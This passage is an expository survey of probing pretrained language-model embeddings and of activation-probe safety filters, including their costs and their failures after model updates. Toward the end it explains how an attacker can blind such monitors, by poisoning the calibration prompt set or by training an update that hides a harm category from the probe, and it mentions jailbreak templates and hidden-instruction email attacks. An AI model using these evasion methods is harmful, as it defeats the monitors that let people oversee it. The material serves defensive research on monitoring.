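Whitening changes how a head uses an embedding, but no head can use information the embedding lacks. Some researchers therefore measure a pretrained model's embeddings before any task training, to see whether this predicts how well a rule learned on some inputs will generalize to others.

### A new relation built on an old one

*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) tests whether fine-tuning on facts about some places generalizes to others. Most language models can complete "Paris is located in" with "Europe". Mehri and Schütze give each continent an arbitrary new label, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia, so that Paris goes with "crab" and Tokyo with "zebra". This relation cannot have appeared in pretraining. They fine-tune a model on some of the places, without mentioning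 continents or the relabelling, and then test it on the rest. If a model trained on the label for Paris answers "crab" for Munich, it must be relying on something it already represented about both cities.

The training sentences present the labels as emblems in a novel, so that the model doesn't learn something false about the world. Each place appears in four wordings, and the test uses a fifth. After 20 passes through the data, every model gave the right label for all its training subjects, so too little training can't explain failures on the other subjects.

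Mehri and Schütze repeated this for 70 relations, such as companies and their headquarters cities, or towns and their population bands. They used eleven models with 2 to 27 billion parameters.

### Readable and merely known

Their main measurement is how well a linear probe can read the original answer, here the continent, from the model before fine-tuning. The probe takes the vector h at the last token of the subject's name and reduces it to 16 numbers,

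z_k = v_k · (h − μ) / σ_k.

Here μ is the average vector, v₁ to v₁₆ are the directions in which the vectors vary most, and σ_k is the standard deviation along v_k. Dividing by σ_k is a form of whitening. A linear head then turns the 16 numbers into a probability for each continent.

The probe uses only the subjects in the fine-tuning set. Mehri and Schütze split these into ten parts and predict each part with a probe fitted to the other nine, choosing the layer by a further split within those nine. The score is the average accuracy over the answers, minus the accuracy of always giving the most common answer.

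A model can know a fact without a probe being able to read it this way. As a comparison, Mehri and Schütze also measured recall, the pretrained model's accuracy when asked for the original answer directly. The table shows how each measure correlates with accuracy on the held-out subjects. Each range covers the eleven models:

| Measure before fine-tuning | Held constant | Correlation with generalisation |
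|---|---|---|
| Linear readability | Nothing | 0.87 to 0.92 |
| Linear readability | Recall | 0.79 to 0.86 |
| Linear readability | All four controls | 0.70 to 0.82 |
| Recall | Nothing | 0.63 to 0.74 |
| Recall | Linear readability | 0.40 to 0.58 |

The four controls are recall, the number of possible answers, the number of training subjects, and how often the subjects' names occur in a large pretraining corpus. Each could raise both scores. For instance, a relation with five answers is easier than one with fifty for both the probe and the fine-tuned model. Holding a control constant means removing the part of each score that the control predicts, then correlating what is left.

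The choice of labels hardly affected the correlation. In the smallest model, it stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 when words from thirteen other categories were used instead of animals.

The fine-tuned models also tended to confuse the subjects that the probe confused, although the probe's answers accounted for only a minority of the errors. If a fine-tuned model answers "zebra" for Munich, it has in effect placed Munich in Asia. Mehri and Schütze translated 37,571 errors back in this way and checked which of several explanations matched each wrong answer, splitting the credit equally when more than one did. The probe's three top answers for the subject accounted for 21.5% of the errors, compared with 8.8% after shuffling each model's wrong answers among its errors. The pretrained model's own three top answers accounted for 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling.

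### What the correlation says about fine-tuning

Mehri and Schütze fine-tuned all the weights of every model, so their result does not show that frozen features beat tuned ones. A linear probe would do equally well if the classes were labelled crab and zebra instead of Europe and Asia, so the study in effect compares a frozen probe with a fine-tuned model on 70 tasks and finds that they do well on the same ones. The correlation would be just as high if fine-tuning scored ten points above or below the probe on every task. The finding supports the part of the claim about pretraining, because the structure of the pretrained embeddings predicts where fine-tuning generalises. It does not settle the part about fine-tuning.

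The result is also a correlation, since nobody tested whether making a relation more linear improves generalisation. Some property outside the four controls might raise both linearity and generalisation, such as how consistently the pretraining text describes European cities in the same way. The shift is also mild, because the held-out subjects come from the same pool as the training subjects and only the wording of the question is new.

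### Later layers that discard information

The probe for each relation could use whichever layer worked best in cross-validation. A standard classifier uses the last layer, and evidence from images suggests this can be a poor choice. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) fitted a linear probe to every layer of image classifiers. In a 19-layer network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the probe on the seventh layer already reached 98% of the final accuracy.

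The remaining layers mainly compressed the embeddings. Embeddings of images from the same class moved closer together, and the number of directions with noticeable variation fell to about ten, the number of classes. Masarczyk and colleagues call the early layers the extractor and the compressing layers the tunnel. The tunnel removes much of the information about differences within a class, which isn't needed to tell the ten classes apart.

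Such information can matter for another task. When the team fitted new probes to ten classes from a different dataset, accuracy was usually highest just before the tunnel and fell inside it. "Out-of-distribution" means something different here than in most of the experiments described so far, because these probes learned from labelled examples of the new data. The test shows whether an embedding retains the information needed for a new task, not whether an existing classifier stays accurate under a shift. Similarly, a backbone tuned only to separate toxic from harmless comments might lose the information that distinguishes an insult from a threat, which would matter only if the website wanted to treat the two differently.

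Some training datasets produce tunnels more often than others. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, trained 64 image networks and fitted 8,604 probes. They measured how much of the best layer's OOD accuracy remained at the penultimate layer, which normally feeds the head. Less than 80% remained in 39 networks, which they count as a strong tunnel, and at least 95% remained in four.

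Randomly cropping and flipping the training images raised the average from 64% to 78%. Adding classes also helped a good deal, even with the number of images fixed at 10,000, but adding images per class made little difference. Increasing one type of network from 11 to 17 layers lowered the share from 89% to 69%. Of eight widely used backbones pretrained on ImageNet's thousand classes, only the two ResNet-50 models had a tunnel, and it was weak.

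Harun and colleagues conclude that the extractor grows with the diversity of the training data until it takes up the whole network. Language models learn from very varied text to choose among tens of thousands of tokens, so by this account pretraining should leave little or no tunnel. Fine-tuning on two labels might produce one. This is an extrapolation, since both studies used only images. Fine-tuning the accident-report classifiers improved their embeddings for new industries, but that doesn't contradict the extrapolation, because the four labels stayed the same.

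ID accuracy is a poor indicator of where a tunnel begins. In one of Harun and colleagues' networks, OOD accuracy started to fall at layer 9, while the ID probe didn't reach 95% of its final accuracy until layer 14.

### Heads on intermediate layers

If late layers discard useful features, retraining the last layer understates how useful the backbone's features are. Uselis and Oh (2025) tested this on nine image datasets in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*. They froze networks already trained for each task and fitted a linear head to each layer. Unlike the tunnel studies, theirs kept the task the same and changed the images, for instance by adding noise or altering the proportions of groups.

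When the head was trained on plenty of labelled OOD examples, the best intermediate layer beat the last layer by 1.6 to 16.8 points in ResNets, a family of convolutional networks. In vision transformers, whose architecture is closer to that of language models, the difference ranged from −0.2 to 1.3 points. The advantage in ResNets may therefore not carry over to text.

Intermediate layers could also help when the head was trained only on ID data. The gain was about 7 points on digits with misleading colours and 20 on photographs of celebrities. However, Uselis and Oh used labelled OOD examples to choose the layer. A developer facing an unknown shift has no such examples, and could end up with a layer inside the tunnel by choosing on ID accuracy.

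### The best layer in language models

The broadest evidence on text comes from *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025), which tested the embeddings from every layer of several language models on 32 tasks, including classification and grouping similar texts. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last layer, with average improvements of 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. A likely reason is that the last layers specialise in predicting the next token.

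The number of tasks on which an earlier layer beat the last is weaker evidence than it seems. If all 25 layers were equally good and differed only by chance, one of the first 24 would still beat the last on 96% of tasks. The size of the gains and the repeated peak near the middle are better evidence. None of this tested distribution shift.

Skean and colleagues also measured compression. They take the variance λᵢ of the embeddings in each direction, convert it to a share pᵢ of the total, and compute the entropy

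S = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ.

The exponential of S is roughly the number of directions in use. Four equal shares give 4, while shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 1.2. In models that predict the next token, this measure drops sharply in the middle layers, close to where the embeddings often work best. In the image classifiers, more compressed representations transferred worse. Low entropy alone therefore doesn't make a layer bad. Its effect probably depends on whether the network has discarded noise or something the task needs.

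*Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) tested whether probes that predict language learners' proficiency from their essays also work on other collections of essays. With the model Qwen3-4B, linear probes on the late layers could still recognise essays of intermediate proficiency from the collection they were trained on, but after about layer 25 they did not generalise to other collections. The paper suggests that the model represents proficiency linearly up to that point and non-linearly afterwards. If so, the information may still be present in layers where a linear probe fails.

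No single layer depth suits every task. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) summarises research finding that early layers suffice for simple tasks, while abstract concepts need deeper ones. *Improving LLM Final Representations with Inter-Layer Geometry* (2026) cites a study in which intermediate layers held factual knowledge better than the last layer. In *LAYERSCOPE* (2026), which covers video and other non-text inputs, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL did best at its final layer on a video task, while some other models did best at their first layer.

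### The layer where safe and unsafe prompts separate

For safety filters, Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, propose a way to choose the layer with few labels. For each layer of a frozen model they compute the direction

w ∝ S_W⁻¹ (h̄₁ − h̄₀),

where h̄₁ and h̄₀ are the average vectors of unsafe and safe prompts and S_W measures the spread within each class. This direction separates the two averages as far as possible relative to that spread. They compute it from 500 labelled prompts, keep the layer with the highest AUROC on another 100, and train an ordinary linear probe there.

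They tested four encoders, which read a text in both directions, and four decoders, which read from left to right. These are some of the AUROC scores by layer. Layer 0 is the model's input, before any transformer layer has combined information from different tokens:

| Model | Test data | Layer 0 | Best layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (encoder) | Human resources | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
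| BERT | ToxiGen (implicit hate speech) | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| UAE-Large (encoder) | Education | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (decoder) | Human resources | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | ToxiGen | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The encoders often scored best in their middle or later layers. In the decoders, scores rose steeply with depth and then levelled off. The selected layer always scored within 0.015 of the best layer, but this is easy to achieve where scores differ little between layers. For BERT on the education prompts, for example, every layer scored 0.97.

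BERT's score of 0.98 at layer 0 is a reason for caution about the data. No transformer layer has processed the prompt at that point, so vocabulary alone almost separates safe from unsafe prompts about human resources. This is consistent with the decoders' low scores at layer 0, which probably arise because the probe reads only the last token, and that token doesn't yet carry information about the others. Part of the rise over the next layers would then come from information about the prompt's words reaching the last token, and only part from the model forming a concept of safety.

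Ermellino and colleagues also report that their probes beat published guard models. On finance prompts, Llama 3.2 3B with a probe had an F1 score of 0.99, compared with 0.88 for the best guard model. But the team trained a separate probe for each dataset and tested it on other prompts from the same dataset. The guard models had no such training, so this mostly compares a classifier on familiar data with classifiers on unfamiliar data.

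### Decodable information and used information

A probe shows that an embedding contains information, but not whether the model or an existing classifier uses it. In the last-layer retraining on toxic comments, for example, the old head did not use features that a new head could easily decode.

Ermellino and colleagues acknowledge that probing is only correlational and add an intervention meant to show cause. They take a prompt that the probe has correctly labelled unsafe, shift its activation x against the probe's direction, and give the result to the same probe. With ŵ for the probe's weights w scaled to length 1, the new score is

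w · (x − αŵ) + b = (w · x + b) − α‖w‖.

The score falls in proportion to α, so every prompt must eventually become "safe". A random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly orthogonal to w, so moving along it hardly changes the score. The experiment found both effects, but they follow from the formula for any linear probe, even one that has learned a meaningless feature. Testing whether the model uses the probe's direction would require passing the altered activation through the remaining layers and checking whether the model's answers change.

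### Features of one dataset

A probe that is very accurate on its own dataset may still have learned something other than the intended concept. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Levinstein and Herrmann, who found that probes trained to tell true statements from false ones failed on negated statements. Inserting "not" should change a truth probe's answer, so these probes had probably learned features that correlated with truth only in their training sentences.

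*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* compares probes on four model families with text-only classifiers. On XSTest, which mixes unsafe prompts with harmless ones that sound dangerous, the probes scored AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93, and the best text-only classifier scored 0.73. When the same classifiers, still trained on XSTest, were tested on OR-Bench, a similar set by other authors, the probes scored 0.67 to 0.84 and the text classifier 0.64. The probes' average lead shrank from about 0.18 to 0.10, which suggests that part of the lead on XSTest depended on how its prompts were written. On OR-Bench, the lead ranged from 0.03 to 0.20 across model families.

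## Safety filters built on a large model's internal states

The linear probes that beat a text-only classifier on OR-Bench used vectors from a language model. Running a large model only to filter prompts would be expensive, but a company that runs a chatbot already pays for this computation because the chatbot has to process every prompt before it can answer. A filter can use the vectors produced during that processing.

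In an Anthropic study, Cunningham and colleagues describe one pairing in which a smaller Claude model screens a larger one's traffic, which raises the cost of running the larger model by about 25%. A linear probe on the larger model's internal states adds almost nothing to that cost. If a layer's vectors have 8,000 numbers, the probe needs about 8,000 multiplications per token, while a separate model with 8 billion weights needs about 8 billion.

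### From token vectors to one score

The chatbot produces a vector for every token, but the filter needs one score for the whole prompt. The Anthropic team compared three ways to compute that score.

The mean probe averages the vectors of all tokens and applies the linear head to the result. As in the Gemini probes, averaging can hide a short harmful passage in a long prompt. In an invented example, the head gives each harmless token a raw score of −2 and each harmful token +4. A prompt has 980 harmless tokens and a harmful passage of 20. Because the head is linear, the score of the average vector is the average of the scores:

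(980 × (−2) + 20 × 4) / 1,000 = −1.88.

This gives a probability of 0.13, so the prompt passes. If the same passage had only ten harmless tokens around it, the average would be +2 and the probability 0.88.

The moving-average probe turns each token's score into a probability s_t and then computes

m_t = 0.5 s_t + 0.5 m_{t−1}.

The prompt's score is the highest value of the moving average m_t. In the example, harmless tokens have a probability of 0.12 and harmful ones 0.98. The moving average rises from 0.12 to 0.55 at the first harmful token, 0.77 at the second and 0.87 at the third, and it reaches 0.98 before the passage ends. Harmless text elsewhere in the prompt no longer lowers the score. However, a long harmless prompt has more chances to contain a token that scores high by accident. The moving average reduces this problem, because a single stray token with a probability of 0.98 would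 raise the average only to 0.55.

The team trained this probe on averaged vectors but tested it on single tokens. Single tokens vary much more than averages do, so the probe needed a penalty on large weights a hundred times as strong as the suffix probe's.

The suffix probe adds a question to the end of the prompt and reads only the vector at the last token. The question is whether the dialogue contains or requests harmful biological information, and it includes a warning that the harm may be hidden in fiction or behind code words. The prompted probe on sentiment is based on the same idea. Because the chatbot has to process the extra words, the suffix probe takes more computation than the other two and slightly delays the answer.

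### Anthropic's comparison

For the bioweapon detectors, Claude models wrote roughly 70,000 training prompts, half dangerous and half harmless, following a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The team also altered prompts, for instance by translating them, encoding them with a cipher or inserting them into a known jailbreak template (text designed to make a chatbot ignore its rules).

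About 4,000 of the dangerous test prompts were built from a fixed set of biology questions, using some disguises that also appeared in the training data and others that did not. Another 2,500 came from people whom Anthropic had asked to attack an earlier defence, and each had drawn a harmful answer from the model. The harmless test data included prompts from OR-Bench, so the team expected more false positives than on ordinary traffic. The shift is therefore from synthetic prompts to a mix of synthetic and human-written ones, with some new disguises but the same topic.

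To focus on usable false-positive rates, the team measured the area under the ROC curve only between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale, so rates from 0.1% to 1% count as much as rates from 1% to 10%. The hypothetical filter from the first section had a standard AUROC of 0.90, but it would score zero on this measure because it ranked a tenth of harmless requests above every harmful one. A perfect detector would score 1, and random guessing would score about 0.02.

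The separate classifiers were language models of five sizes, with all their weights trained on the task data. The table lists the detectors from best to worst. Anthropic keeps the architecture of its models secret, so the compute figures for the three probes and the retrained layer are rough illustrations.

| Detector | What the task data trained | Cost, % of the largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | All weights | 100 |
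| Largest model, one layer retrained | Last layer | about 4 (level with the next row) |
| Large separate model | All weights | 25 |
| Medium separate model | All weights | 9 |
| Moving-average probe on the largest model | Linear head | about 0.1 (level with the next row) |
| Suffix probe on the largest model | Linear head | about 3 |
| Small separate model | All weights | 2 |
| Smallest separate model | All weights | 0.6 |
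| Mean probe on the largest model | Linear head | about 0.1 |

Changing the pooling method took the probe from performing worse than the smallest model to outperforming one that uses 2% as much compute as the chatbot. The backbone stayed the same, so a probe's poor result may be weak evidence of what its backbone contains.

Retraining the last layer also helped substantially. The suffix probe and the retrained layer both use the largest model and an added question, but the suffix probe scored below the medium separate model, while the retrained layer matched the large separate model. Training part of the backbone therefore improved performance, even on prompts that differed from the training data.

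Also retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought little improvement, with no clear trend beyond the variation between runs. The fully trained model still performed slightly better than all of these, so the results support choosing a large backbone over a small one but do not show that freezing it is better than tuning it.

On the training distribution, partly trained classifiers had much higher validation loss than fully trained ones that performed equally well on the held-out tests. Their losses resembled those of far smaller models that did worse on the tests, so a developer who compared the detectors by validation loss would have underrated the partly trained ones. Cunningham and colleagues attribute this mismatch to the larger backbone, which they think generalises better to new inputs. Another possibility is that the partly trained classifiers rank prompts well but have badly scaled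 probabilities, which would raise the loss without affecting the test measure, since that depends only on the order of the scores. The study does not separate these explanations.

The team trained each smaller model on pretraining data proportional to its size. A company that wanted a cheap filter might narrow the gap by training a small model for longer or by training it to imitate a larger one.

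A probe can also act as a first stage that decides which prompts an expensive classifier should see. Harmful requests are so rare that the cost depends almost entirely on harmless ones:

total cost = cost of stage 1 + f × cost of stage 2,

where f is the share of harmless prompts that the first stage passes on. With a probe that costs 0.1% of the largest model and passes on 5% of harmless prompts, the total is 5.1%. In the experiments, a first stage of this kind cut costs more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. Some combinations even beat the largest classifier on its own, probably because the probe cleared harmless prompts that the larger model would have flagged.

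The same arrangement might be easier for an attacker to defeat, since a prompt that fools the probe never reaches the second stage. The human attackers in this study had targeted other models and did not know about these detectors, so the probes' ranking could be different if someone attacked them directly.

### Conversations with high stakes

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, tested the approach on a less clear-cut concept. They call a conversation high-stakes if it suggests that the model's answers or actions could have serious real-world consequences, as medical or investment advice might. Their probes read layer 31 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model with 70 billion weights.

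OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the training examples. In one low-stakes example, a furious user complains about an endless argument over where to have dinner. In a high-stakes one, the user reports negligence at a construction site. The first attempts relied too heavily on particular words, so the team asked GPT-4o to invent situations first and then write messages for them. The team also discarded examples that a bag-of-words classifier could label from words such as "minor".

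The test data came from six other datasets. Five contained natural text, including medical records, conversations between doctors and patients, and attempts to provoke harmful answers, and the sixth was a synthetic set in which a model uses software tools. GPT-4o also labelled these, and the team removed unclear cases and balanced the two classes, which makes the test easier than real traffic. People who checked a sample largely agreed with the labels, but the probes may still have learned patterns specific to GPT-4o's high-stakes labels.

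The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91 on this unfamiliar text. No pooling method is best for every kind of filter. The mean probe was the weakest detector of weapons requests at Anthropic, but here it was among the best, close behind an attention probe that learns how much weight to give each token. Probes that used only the last token did consistently badly. The mean probe probably did better here because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation, while a request about weapons can take up a few words of a long prompt.

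The probes had a higher average AUROC than 1-billion-parameter language models, a fine-tuned 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and prompted models with 8 and 12 billion parameters. Their average was slightly lower than those of a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama and prompted models with 27 and 70 billion parameters. The fine-tuned models' results varied considerably between runs, and McKenzie and colleagues suspect that poor training settings hurt the 12-billion-parameter model, so these comparisons may make the probes look better than they are.

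The prompted 70-billion-weight model is a useful comparison because it has the same backbone as the probe and was given no labelled examples. It scored higher than the probe, so the probe's linear head did not extract everything the backbone could contribute. The prompted model was not fine-tuned, so the study doesn't show whether fine-tuning would have helped or harmed it.

AUROC also overstated how usable the filter was. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither should be used alone where a false alarm directly affects the user.

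Adding 32 labelled examples from the deployment setting to the synthetic training data improved the probe, and adding more made it outperform the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. The fine-tuned models did not receive the same extra examples, so this shows the value of training on deployment data more than an advantage of probes.

Hand-written tests showed that the probe still sometimes relied on obvious signal words, although the team had removed training examples containing them. It flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through the "emergency exit doors", but not the same message without the word "emergency". It could also miss a request that advocated "responsible money laundering".

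Combining a probe with a language model saved money, as it did at Anthropic. McKenzie and colleagues gave the language model the conversations with probe scores closest to the median, then averaged its scores with the probe's. When the language model was the fine-tuned 8-billion-weight Llama, using it to check 40% of conversations worked as well as running it alone on all of them.

### More flexible heads on the same states

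Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, argue that an external language model is an inflexible monitor. It costs a great deal even on obviously harmless prompts, and someone has to prompt or fine-tune it. They propose to make the probe itself stronger for difficult cases by adding terms to the linear score:

s = w₀ + w · z + Σᵣ λᵣ (uᵣ · z)² + …

Here z is the average vector of the prompt, and the vectors uᵣ and weights λᵣ are learned. The squared terms let the filter use products of pairs of numbers in z, and further terms go up to the fifth power. The filter computes the linear part first and adds the rest only while the result remains uncertain.

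The team tested this on WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, many of which were written to deceive a filter. The validation prompts are a random fifth of the training set, and the published test set is separate. The scores are F1 in per cent:

| Backbone | Linear, validation | Linear, test | Polynomial, validation | Polynomial, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.83 | 88.03 | 98.34 | 88.86 |
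| Qwen3 30B | 95.77 | 85.53 | 97.62 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 97.37 | 86.70 | 98.13 | 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.10 | 83.24 | 97.18 | 84.48 |

The extra terms raised the test score by 0.04 to 1.35 points, while replacing the weakest backbone with the strongest raised the linear probe's score by 4.8 points. This again suggests that the backbone matters more than the form of the head. However, the models differ in training as well as size, and the 20-billion-weight model beat the 30-billion-weight one. All the heads scored about ten points or more lower on the test set than on the validation set, a drop far larger than the differences between heads.

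These results do not show how well such probes would replace external monitors in other settings. The main experiments cover harmful prompts from one collection, not harmful answers, and Oldfield and colleagues did not test small training sets. Adding terms to the polynomial also did not always improve the result. Oldfield and colleagues see probes and external monitors as complementary, and a language model could serve as the last stage after the polynomial.

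### When the backbone changes

Updating a chatbot can change the vector it computes for a given prompt, so a probe's head that was trained on the old vectors may no longer fit. This resembles feature distortion, except that the mismatch can affect familiar prompts as well as unfamiliar ones. A separate classifier avoids this problem because it reads text rather than the chatbot's vectors.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, trained toxicity classifiers on frozen embeddings of online comments. To simulate such changes, they then altered the embeddings of the test comments without updating any model. A disturbance of size 0.02, which they describe as a turn of about one degree, reduced AUROC from 85% to 50%. The classifiers still had confidence above 80% in 72% of their errors.

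The disturbance was much larger than one degree. The embeddings have length 1 and 896 dimensions, and the formula adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every dimension. The noise vector therefore has a length of about

0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60,

which turns the embedding by about 31 degrees.

Even this does not fully explain the collapse. The paper estimates that the squared signal is 2.79 times the noise variance, and at that ratio about 95% of typical scores would keep their sign. The results for another kind of drift are even harder to explain. For that drift, the formula adds the same small vector to every embedding, which shifts all scores by nearly the same amount and should hardly affect their order, yet the paper reports a similar collapse.

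Sahoo and colleagues caution that real updates may behave differently. They also claim that instruction tuning (training a model to follow requests) makes comments harder to classify, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tuning, because the tuned model had about seven times as many weights as the untuned one.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested probes on real model updates. Duan trained linear probes for four tasks on two models, with 2 and 7 billion weights, then updated the models in twelve ways and applied the old probes to the updated models' vectors. Some updates used quantisation, which stores the weights with less precision to save memory. Others fine-tuned the model with LoRA, or with QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a quantised model.

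| Update | Median change in AUROC | Probes that lost at least 0.05 | Probes left below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, three kinds | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA merged into the weights | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantisation is meant to preserve what the model computes, and the probes mostly still worked after it. Fine-tuning often damaged them, but far less than the simulated drift did. The damage also depended on the task. Probes for private information lost at least 0.05 in 57% of cases, compared with 36% for harmful prompts and 8% for a task that separates unsafe prompts from harmless ones that sound dangerous. Some of the fine-tuning had changed how the models handle private information, which may partly explain the difference.

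The updated models' vectors still contained most of the information the probes needed. Duan trained new probes on the updated models in 42 cases and recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. As with last-layer retraining on toxic comments, the drop came more from the old head than from the backbone.

### A ranking that survives and a threshold that fails

A probe can fail in use even if its AUROC hardly changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set the threshold of each probe to flag 1% of harmless prompts, kept probe and threshold fixed, and replaced the backbone with a later public version. These are some of their 18 tests:

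| Update | False-positive rate, multiplied by | Harmful prompts caught, before → after (%) | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to instruction-tuned | 17.4 | 39.6 → 79.1 | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruction-tuned | 6.8 | 41.3 → 68.1 | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2 | 42.0 → 57.0 | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8 → 36.5 | 0.978 → 0.973 |

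For the first Mistral update, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The ratio in the table differs slightly from the ratio of these two averages because it is itself an average of ratios over many random splits of the data. In the last row, the filter became too permissive and missed nearly two thirds of harmful prompts. AUROC changed by no more than 0.006 in any of the 18 tests.

Raising all of a filter's scores equally increases its false-positive rate without changing its AUROC. Suppose that scores for harmless prompts are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update raises every score by 1.3, the same threshold flags about 15% of harmless prompts, but AUROC stays the same because scores for harmful prompts rise equally. Even without a shift, increasing the standard deviation to 1.2 would raise the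 false-positive rate from 1% to 2.6%.

Shire and Kim tested whether these two changes were enough to account for the results. They shifted and stretched the old scores to match the mean and spread of the new ones, then counted how many exceeded the threshold. This estimate was within a factor of 1.5 of the real change in the false-positive rate in 57 of 63 combinations of update and layer. Among the 22 combinations where the rate had moved appreciably, the estimate was that close in 17, compared with 9 when they shifted the scores without stretching them.

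The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine tests that began with a base model. In the nine tests that mostly compared instruction-tuned versions with each other, it doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. Updates between instruction-tuned versions may be safer, but prompt format could explain some of the difference. Both models received the raw prompt in the first group, while the instruction-tuned models in the second group received it in their usual chat format.

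The effect of an update on a probe's false-positive rate also seems to depend on the training data. Shire and Kim fine-tuned one Mistral model separately on general instructions and on data about safety. After 25 training steps on general instructions, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target. After the same number of steps on one of the safety datasets, it was 21 times its target. They suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the side the probe treats as harmful, though they ran each kind of training only once.

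Shire and Kim's LoRA updates reduced AUROC by a median of 0.009, compared with 0.037 in Duan's experiments. Shire and Kim do not explain the difference. Duan trained probes on at most about 600 examples, using only the last token and six fixed layers. Shire and Kim trained each probe on 3,200 examples, averaged over tokens and chose the best layer. Duan also included the fragile probes for private information. Any of these choices could contribute to the difference, so neither figure is a general estimate of how much an update reduces a probe's ability to rank examples.

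### Repairing a probe after an update

A developer who has kept the labelled training prompts can run them through the new model once and fit a new head, which takes very little training. Without labels, the right repair depends on what has failed.

Duan's repair addresses the ranking. He ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fitted a matrix A that maps the new vectors back towards the old ones. The old probe is then applied to Aφ(x) instead of the new vector φ(x). This repaired all 111 damaged probes in the experiment by a lenient standard, which required recovering half of the lost AUROC or reaching 0.70. For private information, however, the best repairs restored AUROC to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates.

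Mapping the vectors back does not reliably restore the false-positive rate. When Shire and Kim tried it with one way of fitting the matrix, the rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests. When they restricted the matrix to rotations and reflections, the rate missed in 13 of 27.

Setting a new threshold worked better for this purpose. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the new model and chose the threshold that flags 1% of them. In the nine tests that began with a base model, the average false-positive rate returned to within 2% of its target. A new threshold can't restore ranking ability lost in the update. After the first Mistral update, the filter with its new threshold caught 35.1% of harmful prompts, compared with 39.6% before the update, although AUROC had fallen by only 0.006.

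A developer can also use the stored prompts to check whether a repair is necessary. Counting how many of them score above the old threshold identified 93.6% of the cases where an update had at least doubled or halved the false-positive rate, while a check based on Duan's AUROC criteria identified 1.9%. The stored prompts must be harmless and resemble those the filter will process. If a developer uses unlabelled live traffic instead and the share of harmful prompts in it rises from 1% to 5%, the repair sets the threshold too high and detection drops to between 21% and 32%.

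An attacker who can add prompts to the stored set can raise the filter's threshold. At a target of 1%, at most ten of the 1,000 stored prompts are allowed to score at or above the threshold. If the attacker inserts ten harmful prompts with very high scores, those prompts account for all ten, and the new threshold rises above the score of every harmless prompt. The filter then catches only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts.

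An attacker who controls the update itself can be more selective. Shire and Kim trained updates to hide one category of harm from the probe while leaving the other scores nearly unchanged. For one of the three categories they tried, three of five runs succeeded without triggering either the AUROC check or a check of the false-positive rate estimated from the stored harmless prompts. A secret set of labelled harmful prompts from each category exposed all three successful attacks, but Shire and Kim designed this check after seeing the results and did not test it against an attacker who knew about it.

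## Safety filters tested on datasets they were never trained on

A filter's head can fail when a chatbot update changes the backbone, but it can also fail on an unchanged backbone if prompts come from a source absent from its training data. Leave-one-dataset-out testing measures the second kind of failure. Researchers train a head on all but one of the datasets in a collection, test it on the one they left out, and repeat this for each dataset.

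The usual alternative is cross-validation. Researchers mix the prompts from all the datasets, split them at random into perhaps five parts, and use each part to test a head trained on the other four. Every part contains prompts from every dataset, so each head is tested only on datasets that were also in its training data.

### Why a random split flatters a filter

Attack datasets often contain only attacks, so researchers take harmless prompts from other datasets. Any feature that identifies the dataset then also predicts the label.

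Two email datasets show the problem. The Enron corpus contains ordinary business emails, all harmless. Every email in LLMail is an attack with hidden instructions meant to hijack an AI assistant, and all of them share the same layout. A head could learn to recognise Enron's office correspondence and LLMail's layout. In a random split, it would then label nearly every email correctly without having learned anything about hidden instructions.

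Max Fomin of the security company Zenity tested heads on both collections in *When Benchmarks Lie*. A head wrongly flagged 0.8% of Enron emails when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it included none. Without the Enron emails, most of the emails left in the training data were attacks, so the head may have learned to treat the email format itself as a warning sign. Having less training data probably doesn't explain the increase, because the Enron emails made up less than a tenth of the collection.

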